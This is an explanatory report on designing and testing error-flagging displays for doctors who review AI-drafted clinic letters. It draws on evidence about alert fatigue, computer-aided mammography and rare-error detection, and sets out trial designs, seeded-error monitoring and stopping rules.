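Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The software had shown them about 1.3 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts. Ancker and colleagues looked for what predicted whether clinicians accepted a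 reminder:

- **Number:** for each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any of them.
- **Repetition:** acceptance was 10% lower for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that a clinician had already seen for the same patient that year.
- **Workload:** the number of patients or visits made no clear difference.
- **Time:** clinicians did not become less responsive to six newly introduced reminders over the following months.

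These comparisons are between clinicians, so those who received many reminders may have differed in other ways. Responses can also fade with time. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

Clinicians may keep heeding an alert for longer if it tells them something new. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers an alert for patients whose genes affect how they process certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted between 60% and 66% of these alerts every year from 2020 to 2024. They accepted 40% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before and 96% (912 of 949) otherwise. They may have reasoned that a patient who had already taken the drug could tolerate it.

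### Fewer alerts and graded alerts

Showing fewer alerts can increase acceptance only slightly. A hospital in Baltimore switched off its intermediate-severity drug interaction alerts and kept the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compared the five months before and after the change. The share of drug orders that triggered an alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, but acceptance rose only from 5.3% to 7.4%. Doctors didn't pay more attention to other warnings either. Among orders with a single alert, acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%.

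Among the same single-alert orders, doctors' acceptance rate for interaction alerts nearly doubled, from 2.1% to 3.9%, but the number they accepted fell from 398 to 175. Some of the 223 lost acceptances might have prevented harm. A team that raises the cut-off for flags should therefore count the errors that reviewers correct, as well as the share of flags they act on.

Grading alerts by severity has produced stronger results, though not in a randomised trial. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same interaction checker. One varied the display of alerts by severity, and the other displayed them all alike. Doctors complied with 29% of alerts at the first hospital and 10% at the second. For the most severe alerts, the figures were 100% and 34%, but the first hospital used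 hard stops for these, which doctors couldn't simply override. Compliance with moderately severe alerts, which are a better guide to the effect of grading alone, was also 29% against 10%. Other differences between the hospitals could explain part of the gap.

Hard stops can delay treatment. The systematic review *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* describes an alert close to a hard stop that caused clinically important delays. It also found that only interruptive alerts had support from randomised trials. Highlights on a draft are passive, since the doctor can read past them.

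Interrupting people doesn't always help, though. *Impact of an Electronic Health Record–Based Interruptive Alert Among Patients With Headaches* reports a randomised trial across 38 clinics in which doctors overrode or dismissed 83% of the alerts and patients' headaches didn't improve. Of the patients whose records the researchers reviewed, 46% either had no confirmed headache disorder or were already seeing a neurologist.

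### Cancers the software did not mark

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks areas of a breast X-ray, or mammogram, that may contain a cancer. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, studied what happens when the marks are wrong. Twenty professional readers saw, with the software's marks, mammograms from 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer. Nineteen other readers saw the same mammograms without marks. The researchers deliberately chose many cancers that the software had missed.

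| Mammograms | Correct decisions with CAD | Correct decisions without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, no marks | 94% | 88% |

Readers with CAD found less than half as many of the unmarked cancers as readers without it. They also did better on healthy women's unmarked mammograms, which suggests they may have taken the absence of marks as a sign that nothing was wrong. This happened even though they had been told in training to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the marks.

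Alberdi and colleagues couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The readers with CAD also did 9 points worse on correctly marked cancers, which could be due to chance but may mean they were weaker readers. Subtracting that gap from the 25-point gap on unmarked cancers still leaves 16 points. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films, and without them the gap on unmarked cancers was 21 points (33% against 54%).

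The software missed two-thirds of the cancers in this test, about twice its usual share, and nobody had told the readers this. In the larger, earlier trial, CAD had no significant effect on average performance. AuntMinnieEurope reports that a later analysis of that trial found both benefits and harms, depending on the reader's skill and the difficulty of the case.

Laboratory studies have since found the same pattern. In several summarised in *The message matters*, people missed more cancers with CAD than without it if the mark was absent or in the wrong place. Alberdi and colleagues thought readers might stop searching too soon, or might notice the abnormality but dismiss it because the software didn't mark it. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* supports the second explanation, since people in one experiment more often mistook cancers for benign masses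 when a mark was in the wrong place.

Experience only partly protects people against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

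People don't always trust software more than colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, when the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reading came from an AI as if it came from a person. The second readers' explicit job was to judge someone else's conclusion, which is close to a doctor's job when reviewing a draft.

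### Rare errors

People also miss more errors simply because errors are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped mammograms from 50 women with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. About 1% of the women screened in that period had cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. When six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half had cancer, they missed 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory.

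The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers, but controlled experiments also suggest that people miss more targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when they appeared half the time, 16% when they appeared 10% of the time and 30% when they appeared 1% of the time. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they report one.

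If 0.5% of claims are wrong, a doctor reading letters of 40 claims each will see about one wrong claim in every five letters. Error rates were far higher in the highlighting experiments, so those experiments may overstate how many errors doctors would catch in practice, with or without flags. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), clinicians in a study by Bergman and colleagues reported errors in 6.2% of AI-generated notes, while an automated reviewer reported them in 24.4% of the same notes. The clinicians may have missed errors, the automated reviewer may have raised false alarms, or both.

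### The net effect on the letter

Whether flags help overall depends on how many errors the doctor gains in flagged text and loses elsewhere. Suppose the specialist finds 40% of wrong claims without flags. With flags, the specialist finds 85% of the wrong claims that have a flag but only 30% of those that don't. If r is the detector's recall, the share found is

0.85r + 0.30(1 − r).

At a recall of 80%, this is 0.68 + 0.06, or 74%. In the letter with two wrong claims, the specialist would find 1.48 of them on average instead of 0.8. The flags break even when the formula gives 40%, which happens at a recall of about 18%. In general, the break-even recall is

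(n − u) / (a − u),

where n is the share of errors found without flags, a the share of flagged errors found and u the share of unflagged errors found. The formula applies only if a is greater than n. If it isn't, and u is below n, flags do harm at any recall.

| Scenario | n | a | u | Found at 80% recall | Break-even recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 40% | 85% | 30% | 74% | 18% |
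| Unflagged errors overlooked as often as unmarked cancers | 40% | 85% | 18% | 72% | 33% |
| Only flagged claims read | 40% | 85% | 0% | 68% | 47% |
| Only flagged claims read, by someone careful without flags | 60% | 85% | 0% | 68% | 71% |
| Flagged errors corrected as often as in the translation experiment | 40% | 60% | 30% | 54% | 33% |
| Half of flagged errors found, nothing else read | 40% | 50% | 0% | 40% | 80% |
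| Flags heeded as rarely as drug interaction alerts | 40% | 20% | 30% | 22% | None |

If flags mark 80% of errors and the doctor deals with them properly, they don't do harm in any of these scenarios, even when the doctor neglects unflagged text. Alarm fatigue is the bigger threat. If the doctor still finds 30% of unflagged errors, flags do harm once the doctor finds fewer than 42.5% of flagged ones. The last row is probably too pessimistic, because doctors override many alerts for good reasons and may respond better to a flag on a real error.

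A weaker detector leaves more errors in the unflagged text. If it flagged only 40% of errors, a doctor who read only the flagged claims would find 34% of all errors, fewer than a doctor would find without flags.

False flags can also change which cut-off helps reviewers find more errors. Under the starting assumptions, reviewers find 63% of errors with the strict cut-off, which has a recall of 60%, and 74% with the loose one. But the loose cut-off adds 3.4 flags per letter. If these lower the share of flagged errors that reviewers find from 85% to below 71%, reviewers find more errors with the strict cut-off. A single extra flag would lower that share from 85% to about 60% if it had the same effect as one extra reminder in Ancker and colleagues' data. This comparison is rough, because a reminder about a vaccine is very different from a mark on a sentence.

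The starting assumptions seem less plausible when errors are rare. At an error rate of 0.5%, 100 letters would contain 20 wrong claims. The specialist would find eight of them without flags and about 15 with the loose cut-off, but would also see almost 400 false flags. After so many false flags, a specialist seems unlikely to keep checking carefully enough to find 85% of the flagged errors.

An average can also improve while the most dangerous error becomes harder to find. If the detector relies on token probability and the model gave the apixaban dose a high probability, the detector won't flag it. The specialist's chance of finding that error falls from 40% to 30%, even if the flags help the specialist find most other errors.

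### From alarms and images to text

No published study appears to have tracked flags on individual spans of text over weeks of real use. It is therefore unknown how quickly doctors would start to ignore highlights, and the evidence from alerts is only a partial substitute. An alert interrupts a decision the doctor has just made and takes a click to dismiss, whereas a highlight appears on someone else's draft and takes no effort to ignore. Highlights are therefore less annoying, but the software keeps no record of ignored flags unless it prompts the doctor for a response.

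The reasons people ignore alerts probably apply to marked text too, since numerous, repetitive and mostly false warnings give them little reason to check. In an early sign of this, some participants in Kuhn and colleagues' experiment with speech transcripts said they had started ignoring the marks after correcting only three transcripts.

Mammograms differ from letters in other ways. A radiologist searches an image for faint signs and has no answer to compare it with, while the specialist can look up the dose. The specialist also has to read the letter to know what it says, so skipping unmarked text is less natural than cutting short a visual search. But a doctor could easily read a sentence without checking it against the record.

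The closest parallel in text is Vertanen and Kristensson's dictation experiment, where people seemed to find fewer of the errors that had no visible underline, though that could be chance. Marks can also reassure people directly. *HoT* (2025) tested highlights on the facts that supported an AI's answer. People judged answers with highlights about 24% faster, in 47 seconds instead of 62, but the highlights also tended to make them believe an answer was right.

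In Alberdi and colleagues' study, the gap between readers with and without CAD was 25 points for mammograms with no marks and 13 points for those with a misplaced mark. A mammogram with no marks resembles a letter with no flags, and one with a misplaced mark resembles a letter whose only flag is on a correct claim. If text works the same way, reviewers most need help with letters that have no flags.

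### Keeping flags worth checking

The simplest improvement is to stop repeating flags. In Ancker and colleagues' data, about a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts that a typical clinician received were repeats for the same patient in the same year. If the specialist has confirmed that a patient has no history of bleeding, the software can store the dated confirmation and leave the claim unflagged in the next letter, unless the record has changed. Repetition was clearly linked to lower acceptance, but the study was observational and did not test the effect of removing repeats.

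Grading flags by possible harm is also worth trying. The software could mark a suspect dose of a blood thinner prominently and put a doubtful clinic date in a list at the end. Paterno and colleagues' results suggest that people respond better when serious warnings look different from minor ones.

Some software learns which alerts each doctor tends to dismiss and hides similar ones. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, this has been feasible in single-site studies. It could be dangerous for draft letters, because if a doctor wrongly dismissed flags on doses, the software would learn to stop showing them. It is safer for the software to learn from dismissals that a second person has checked.

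### Keeping people reading unmarked text

One way to catch more errors in unmarked text is to let reviewers read the draft before they see any flags. Kunar tested this order with 20 people who had no training in mammography. In one session, they saw each mammogram with its marks already on it. In another, they searched the mammogram and gave an answer before seeing the marks, and could then change their answer. Searching first reduced the share of missed cancers from 29% to 21%, without a clear increase in false alarms.

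The gain from reading first came from cancers where the mark was in the wrong place. For cancers with no mark, there was no clear difference, and people missed more of the correctly marked cancers (11% instead of 6%), perhaps because they stuck to their first answer. Reading first may therefore help when a false flag would draw the specialist away from the real error, but there is little reason to expect it to help with letters that have no flags. It also takes longer, and people may read less carefully if they know that flags will follow. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study in which people looked at less of the image on their first search if they expected marks to follow.

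In Kunar's other experiment, people who could choose whether to see the marks did so only 34% of the time. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the marks appeared automatically, but they raised fewer false alarms.

*Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* found that telling people about the software's mistakes can also help. The wording should cover missed errors as well as false flags. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, radiologists took the software's false-alarm rate into account when the software had flagged a mammogram but not when it had found nothing. A letter without flags could carry the message "This check misses about one wrong claim in five", if local tests support that figure. As with Bo and colleagues' disclaimer, the effect may fade with daily use.

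Checks that don't depend on flags, such as a forced check of every high-risk dose, give more direct protection. The software can also pick one unflagged claim at random in each letter and show it beside the record. Checking one claim in 40 would seldom catch an error, so it would mainly keep the doctor in the habit of opening the record. A second reader could also check the riskiest documents. Kunar and colleagues found in earlier work that two people missed fewer rare cancers than one, but using a second reader roughly doubles the staff time.

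Reviewers may also miss fewer errors if they see errors more often. Evans and colleagues mention laboratory evidence that a burst of images with many targets can reduce misses when targets later become rare. A hospital could start a review session with a few practice letters that contain known errors, then show the doctor which errors they missed. It could also hide known errors in real letters to monitor how well doctors catch them (see the section on testing), as long as the software removes the errors before anyone sends the letters.

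## Testing a review interface before and after release

Testers can find out whether a new display helps by planting known errors in letters and counting how many the reviewers correct. A trial before release shows whether the display works at all, and planting a few errors in live letters after release shows whether it still works once doctors are used to it.

### A trial with three displays

Suppose a hospital wants to add highlights to the software its doctors use to check draft letters. The trial assigns reviewers at random to one of three displays:

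- **Current:** the interface doctors use now, with no marks.
- **New:** the same letters with the detector's highlights.
- **New with expert marks:** the same style of highlight, but doctors who know the seeded errors have marked every one.

The third group shows what the display could achieve with a nearly perfect score, as the marks based on other translators' edits did in the translation experiment. If expert marks help reviewers find many more errors and the detector's marks don't, the display works and the detector is too weak. If even expert marks make no difference, a better detector won't help, and the team should look at how visible the marks are and how long each one takes to check.

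Each reviewer checks 30 letters, each containing 40 claims. Ten of the letters have one seeded error each, so about 0.8% of the claims are wrong. This is much closer to the 0.5% estimated from the Davis pilot than the error rates in the highlighting experiments were. At three minutes per letter, the work takes 90 minutes. Experts should correct the letters before the trial so that few errors remain besides the seeded ones.

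### Choosing the seeded errors

Five of the ten errors should be ones the detector flags and five ones it misses. To get both kinds, the team plants more errors than it needs, runs the detector at the planned cut-off and picks five from each group. All three displays must use the same errors, because the ones the detector misses may also be harder for people to find.

In real use, a detector with 80% recall misses one error in five, not half of them, so the team has to weight the results. The figures below are invented.

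| Display | Found, errors the detector flags | Found, errors the detector misses | Weighted for 80% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 45% | 40% | 44% |
| New | 75% | 30% | 66% |
| New with expert marks | 80% | 78% | 80% |

In this example, the new display helps reviewers overall, but they find fewer of the errors it leaves unmarked. A perfect detector would add about 14 more points.

Each seeded error needs a definite location and correction. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes a good procedure, in which researchers put one error into an otherwise correct text and checked by hand that they had introduced no others. The best seeded errors for a hospital are copies of mistakes the drafting model has made.

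The mix of errors in a trial affects its result. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos and caught 29% of the smallest planted errors but 55% of the largest. The errors the interface flags and the errors it misses should therefore be about equally serious. The trial also needs some omissions, counted separately. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the seven that no AI system caught were all omissions.

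Testing an interface with errors that are too odd can give false reassurance. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, planted errors such as "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never" and deliberately left them unmarked. Professional translators who saw AI marks elsewhere in the text marked 71% of these errors, compared with 56% for translators who saw no AI marks. So AI marks didn't seem to make people neglect unmarked text, as they may have done with mammograms, but nonsense is much easier to notice than a plausible wrong dose. Translators with AI marks also did worse on another measure. They scored the damaged version lower than the original 76% of the time, compared with 86% for translators without them.

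### What to measure

The trial should record five outcomes:

- **Flagged errors found:** the share of errors the detector flags that reviewers correct.
- **Unflagged errors found:** the share of errors the detector misses that reviewers correct.
- **Correct text wrongly changed:** the number of correct claims per letter that reviewers make wrong.
- **Time:** the minutes spent on each letter, with separate figures for letters with and without flags.
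- **Sources opened:** how often reviewers open the record, and for which claims.

A test should count an error as found only if the final letter is right. Experts in *EduPanel* often disagreed with planted errors but rarely revised their own ratings. Vague doubts are even less useful. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people reviewed AI-written passages with planted faults. They agreed with 24% of the faulty passages when they reported noticing the specific problem, 90% when they only suspected something was wrong, and 92% when they noticed nothing.

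Asking reviewers what they noticed also gives too high an estimate of how often they catch faults. In one condition of that experiment, people reported noticing the planted fault in 50% of the faulty responses, but their requests for changes named it in only 38%.

Agreement between reviewers is a poor substitute for accuracy, because marks can lead reviewers to make the same mistake, such as two doctors both leaving the wrong apixaban dose in a letter. When Zouhar and colleagues scored translations from the errors people had marked, the correlation between two annotators' scores was 0.33 without AI marks and 0.67 with them. Much of the increase came from annotators starting with the same marks.

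Reviewers can trust a display more because it looks thorough, even if they catch no more errors. Satisfaction is also a poor measure of accuracy, since people's preferences didn't match their accuracy in Kamei and colleagues' experiment or in the meal experiment. Trust and satisfaction ratings can't show whether a display helps reviewers catch errors, but they are still worth collecting because doctors may refuse to use a display they hate.

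### How many reviewers

Suppose reviewers find 50% of the seeded errors with the current display, and the hospital wants to be able to detect a rise to 65%. For a two-sided test at 5% significance with 80% power, the number of independent observations per group is

n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ is 0.50, p₂ is 0.65 and p̄ is their average, 0.575. The result is about 170.

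Ten errors reviewed by one doctor aren't independent, because a careful doctor tends to find most of them and a hurried one tends to miss most. If m is the number of errors per reviewer and ρ the correlation between a reviewer's results, the team has to multiply n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With ten errors and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9. The trial then needs 323 observations per group, which requires 33 reviewers per group, or 99 for three groups. The table shows how the number of reviewers per group changes with other assumptions.

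| Seeded errors per reviewer | Correlation 0.05 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41 | 48 | 75 |
| 10 | 25 | 33 | 63 |
| 20 | 17 | 25 | 57 |

If reviewers differ a lot, giving each one more errors barely helps. A small pilot can roughly estimate the correlation. The hospital needs about 40 reviewers per group if it compares both new displays with the current one and splits the 5% significance level between the two tests.

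These numbers are for all ten errors together. A group of 33 reviewers sees only 165 of the errors the detector misses, which is enough to detect a fall in the share they catch from 50% to about 32%, but not a much smaller fall. Detecting a fall from 40% to 30% would take about 100 reviewers per group. A trial with 33 per group could easily miss the harm in the invented results above, so a non-significant difference wouldn't prove that reviewers still read unmarked text.

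The trial should also draw its errors from a larger pool, such as 60, and give each reviewer a different ten. Otherwise the result might depend on a few unusual errors. The analysis should then allow for differences between errors as well as between reviewers.

A hospital with few doctors can have each one use all three displays on different letters. Kamei and colleagues did this with a Latin square, a plan that rotates the displays so that each appears equally often in each position. This design needs fewer people because each reviewer serves as their own comparison. But experience with one display can affect behaviour with the next, so separate groups are safer if the hospital has enough doctors. Zouhar and colleagues found that translators' acceptance of the AI's marks fell from 84% in the document just before a planted error that the AI had left unmarked to 73% in the document just after.

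### Seeded errors in live work

Airports have long used seeded targets to test people at work. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, then tells the security officer whether they caught it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) that under EU rules, officers at many airports who fall below a minimum detection rate must retrain and pass a test before they can screen bags again.

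Officers at the airport in the study caught 88% of the projected threats, but they would probably catch a smaller share of real ones. When 51 officers rated a sample of the images, about a third looked unrealistic. Some showed a threat where no terrorist would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. A similarly unrealistic test error in a clinic letter would be a 500 mg dose of apixaban. Riz à Porta and colleagues also warn that officers may learn to look for signs of a fake image instead of for threats.

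Evans and colleagues did this in a hospital by inserting mammograms with known results into routine screening. The radiologists had consented in advance, and an ethics board had approved the study. Each inserted case had a fictitious name, date of birth and number, and the researchers kept it out of official reports. Radiologists learned that a case was a test only if they tried to file an abnormal result. None reported recognising one during normal work, and the researchers suggest the method could become part of routine quality checks.

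A specialist would notice a letter about an invented patient, so the hospital has to seed errors in letters about real ones. Safe removal is then essential:

1. The software stores the clean draft and puts the error only in the copy on the doctor's screen.
2. It blocks printing, copying and sending while the error is there.
3. When the doctor tries to sign, it reveals the error, restores the original words and keeps the doctor's other changes.
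4. The doctor checks the restored passage and signs.
5. If any step fails, the software holds the letter and alerts a person.

Doctors should know that the hospital seeds errors, but not when. The software should not add errors to urgent letters or to any letter that a doctor might act on before signing, for example by reading a dose to a patient over the phone.

Suppose 20 doctors each sign 20 letters a week, and the software seeds one error in every 50 letters, or eight a week. If each letter has 40 claims and 0.5% of them are wrong, the letters already contain about 80 real errors a week, so seeding increases the total by only a tenth. After 12 weeks, the hospital could estimate the clinic's detection rate to within about 12 percentage points.

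Each doctor would have seen only about five seeded errors by then. Even a doctor who found all five could have a true detection rate as low as 48%, so the hospital shouldn't use these figures to judge individuals.

A clinic should not expect seeding errors to make doctors better at telling correct text from incorrect text. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) used two laboratory experiments to compare two ways of searching images for rare targets. Either two people searched each image, or one person searched it and also saw many extra images that always contained a target. In the more realistic experiment, the extra targets raised both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, with no convincing gain in people's ability to tell targets from non-targets. A clinic that seeds many errors should therefore watch for doctors changing correct text.

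### Edit logs and time per page

Edit logs show how often doctors change flagged claims, but not whether the flags were right. Suppose doctors edit 100 of 1,000 flagged claims. A second person checks 50 of the edited claims against the record and finds that 30 were wrong in the draft, then checks 50 of the unedited ones and finds that one was wrong. At those rates, about 60 of the edited claims and 18 of the unedited ones were wrong, so precision is about 7.8%. Counting every edit as a correct flag would give 10% and miss the roughly 18 errors that doctors left in place. That estimate of 18 is based on one error in a sample of 50, so the true number could be close to 100. The checker should also sample unflagged claims, because otherwise the hospital can't estimate recall.

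Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking how many notes are left unedited and how many are heavily edited, since a change in either number could mean that doctors are reviewing differently. Each clinic needs its own baseline because the normal amount of editing varies by specialty. In their pilot, the median note had 8% of its words changed in family practice and 34% in ear, nose and throat medicine. Doctors took a median of 38 seconds to fill in their error survey, so a hospital could ask for a few every month.

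Logged behaviour can also change because the drafts change. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used audit logs to track 75 health professionals' use of AI-drafted messages to patients. Use rose from 12% to 20% as the prompts improved. A hospital that looked only at staff behaviour might mistake such a rise for a change in how carefully staff review the drafts.

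Time per page is easy to record, but a fall may mean either that links have made checking quicker or that doctors have stopped checking. If doctors find as many seeded errors as before, checking has probably become quicker. Very short times on letters with no flags are the clearest sign that doctors have stopped checking, because nobody can compare 40 claims with a record in ten seconds.

Reviewers can miss errors for reasons unrelated to the display. For example, a doctor with 40 letters to sign before lunch will miss errors with any display. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that a reviewer's formal presence can hide a lack of real control, and recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence and authority to do the job.

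The hospital should also log the errors that patients, pharmacists and family doctors report later. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a similar record of defects in AI companies' research, including how serious each defect was and whether it was found during review, after review or in use. Reported errors are only a fraction of those that reviewers miss, but they are real and can be used as new seeded errors.

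### Updates and stopping rules

The hospital has to recalibrate after every update (see the section on marked spans), because the best cut-off can differ widely between models. Kuhn and colleagues tested nine speech recognisers and found that the best cut-offs ranged from a confidence of 0.55 to 0.94. To measure recall, the hospital should keep a fixed set of seeded letters and run each new version of the detector on it. To measure precision and calibration, it needs to label a fresh set of drafts from the new drafting model, because seeded letters contain too many errors.

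The team should write the rules for switching flags off before release, when nobody yet has a reason to defend the new display. A reasonable set would be:

- Switch flags off when the model, prompt or detector changes, until the new version passes both tests.
- Switch them off if doctors find 27 or fewer of a block of 50 seeded errors.
- Switch them off if audited precision stays below an agreed minimum for two months.
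- Stop seeding at once if a seeded error ever reaches a signed letter.

The figure of 27 comes from an example in which doctors find 44% of seeded errors without flags and 66% with them. If flags are still working that well, a block of 50 has about a 5% chance of triggering the rule by accident. If detection has fallen back to 44%, the chance is about 94%. At eight seeded errors a week, each block takes about six weeks, so a false alarm would occur roughly once every two and a half years. Results are comparable between blocks only if the detector flags the same share of seeded errors in each.

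The 44% should come from live work, not from the trial. Radiologists missed far more of the same cancers in normal work than in the laboratory, and doctors may also catch fewer errors in a busy clinic. The hospital should therefore start seeding errors about three months before it turns the flags on.

### Signs of common faults

| Fault | Signs in the trial | Signs after release |
|---|---|---|
| The score marks wording, not facts | Expert marks help but the detector's marks don't | Most flags fall on correct claims, and edits under them mainly swap synonyms |
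| Reviewers read only the marks | They find more flagged errors but fewer unflagged ones than with the current display | Few edits outside the marks; letters with no flags take seconds |
| Reviewers click through checks | Errors remain in claims they confirmed | Confirmations take a second or two, with the record unopened or closed at once |
| Reviewers trust the marks too much | They change more correct text, mostly under flags | The second checker finds new errors in edited claims |
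| Alarm fatigue | Detection of flagged errors falls from the first letters to the last | Detection of flagged errors falls over weeks while recall on the fixed set stays the same |
| The display is weak | Even expert marks don't help | Doctors find no more seeded errors than before release |

Doctors may edit fewer flagged claims because they are tired of flags, or because a better drafting model has left fewer errors to correct. The team can use the seeded errors to tell which. If doctors still correct as many flagged seeded errors as before, they are probably still checking the flags, and the team should check whether the flags' precision has fallen. If doctors correct fewer, they are probably paying less attention to the flags.

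A forced check can also fail when a doctor completes it from memory, for example by typing the usual 5 mg of apixaban without opening the medication list. The log would show a completed check of normal length and a dose that matches the draft. Only the unopened list and the error left in the letter would reveal the problem, so the software needs to record what doctors open as well as what they enter.
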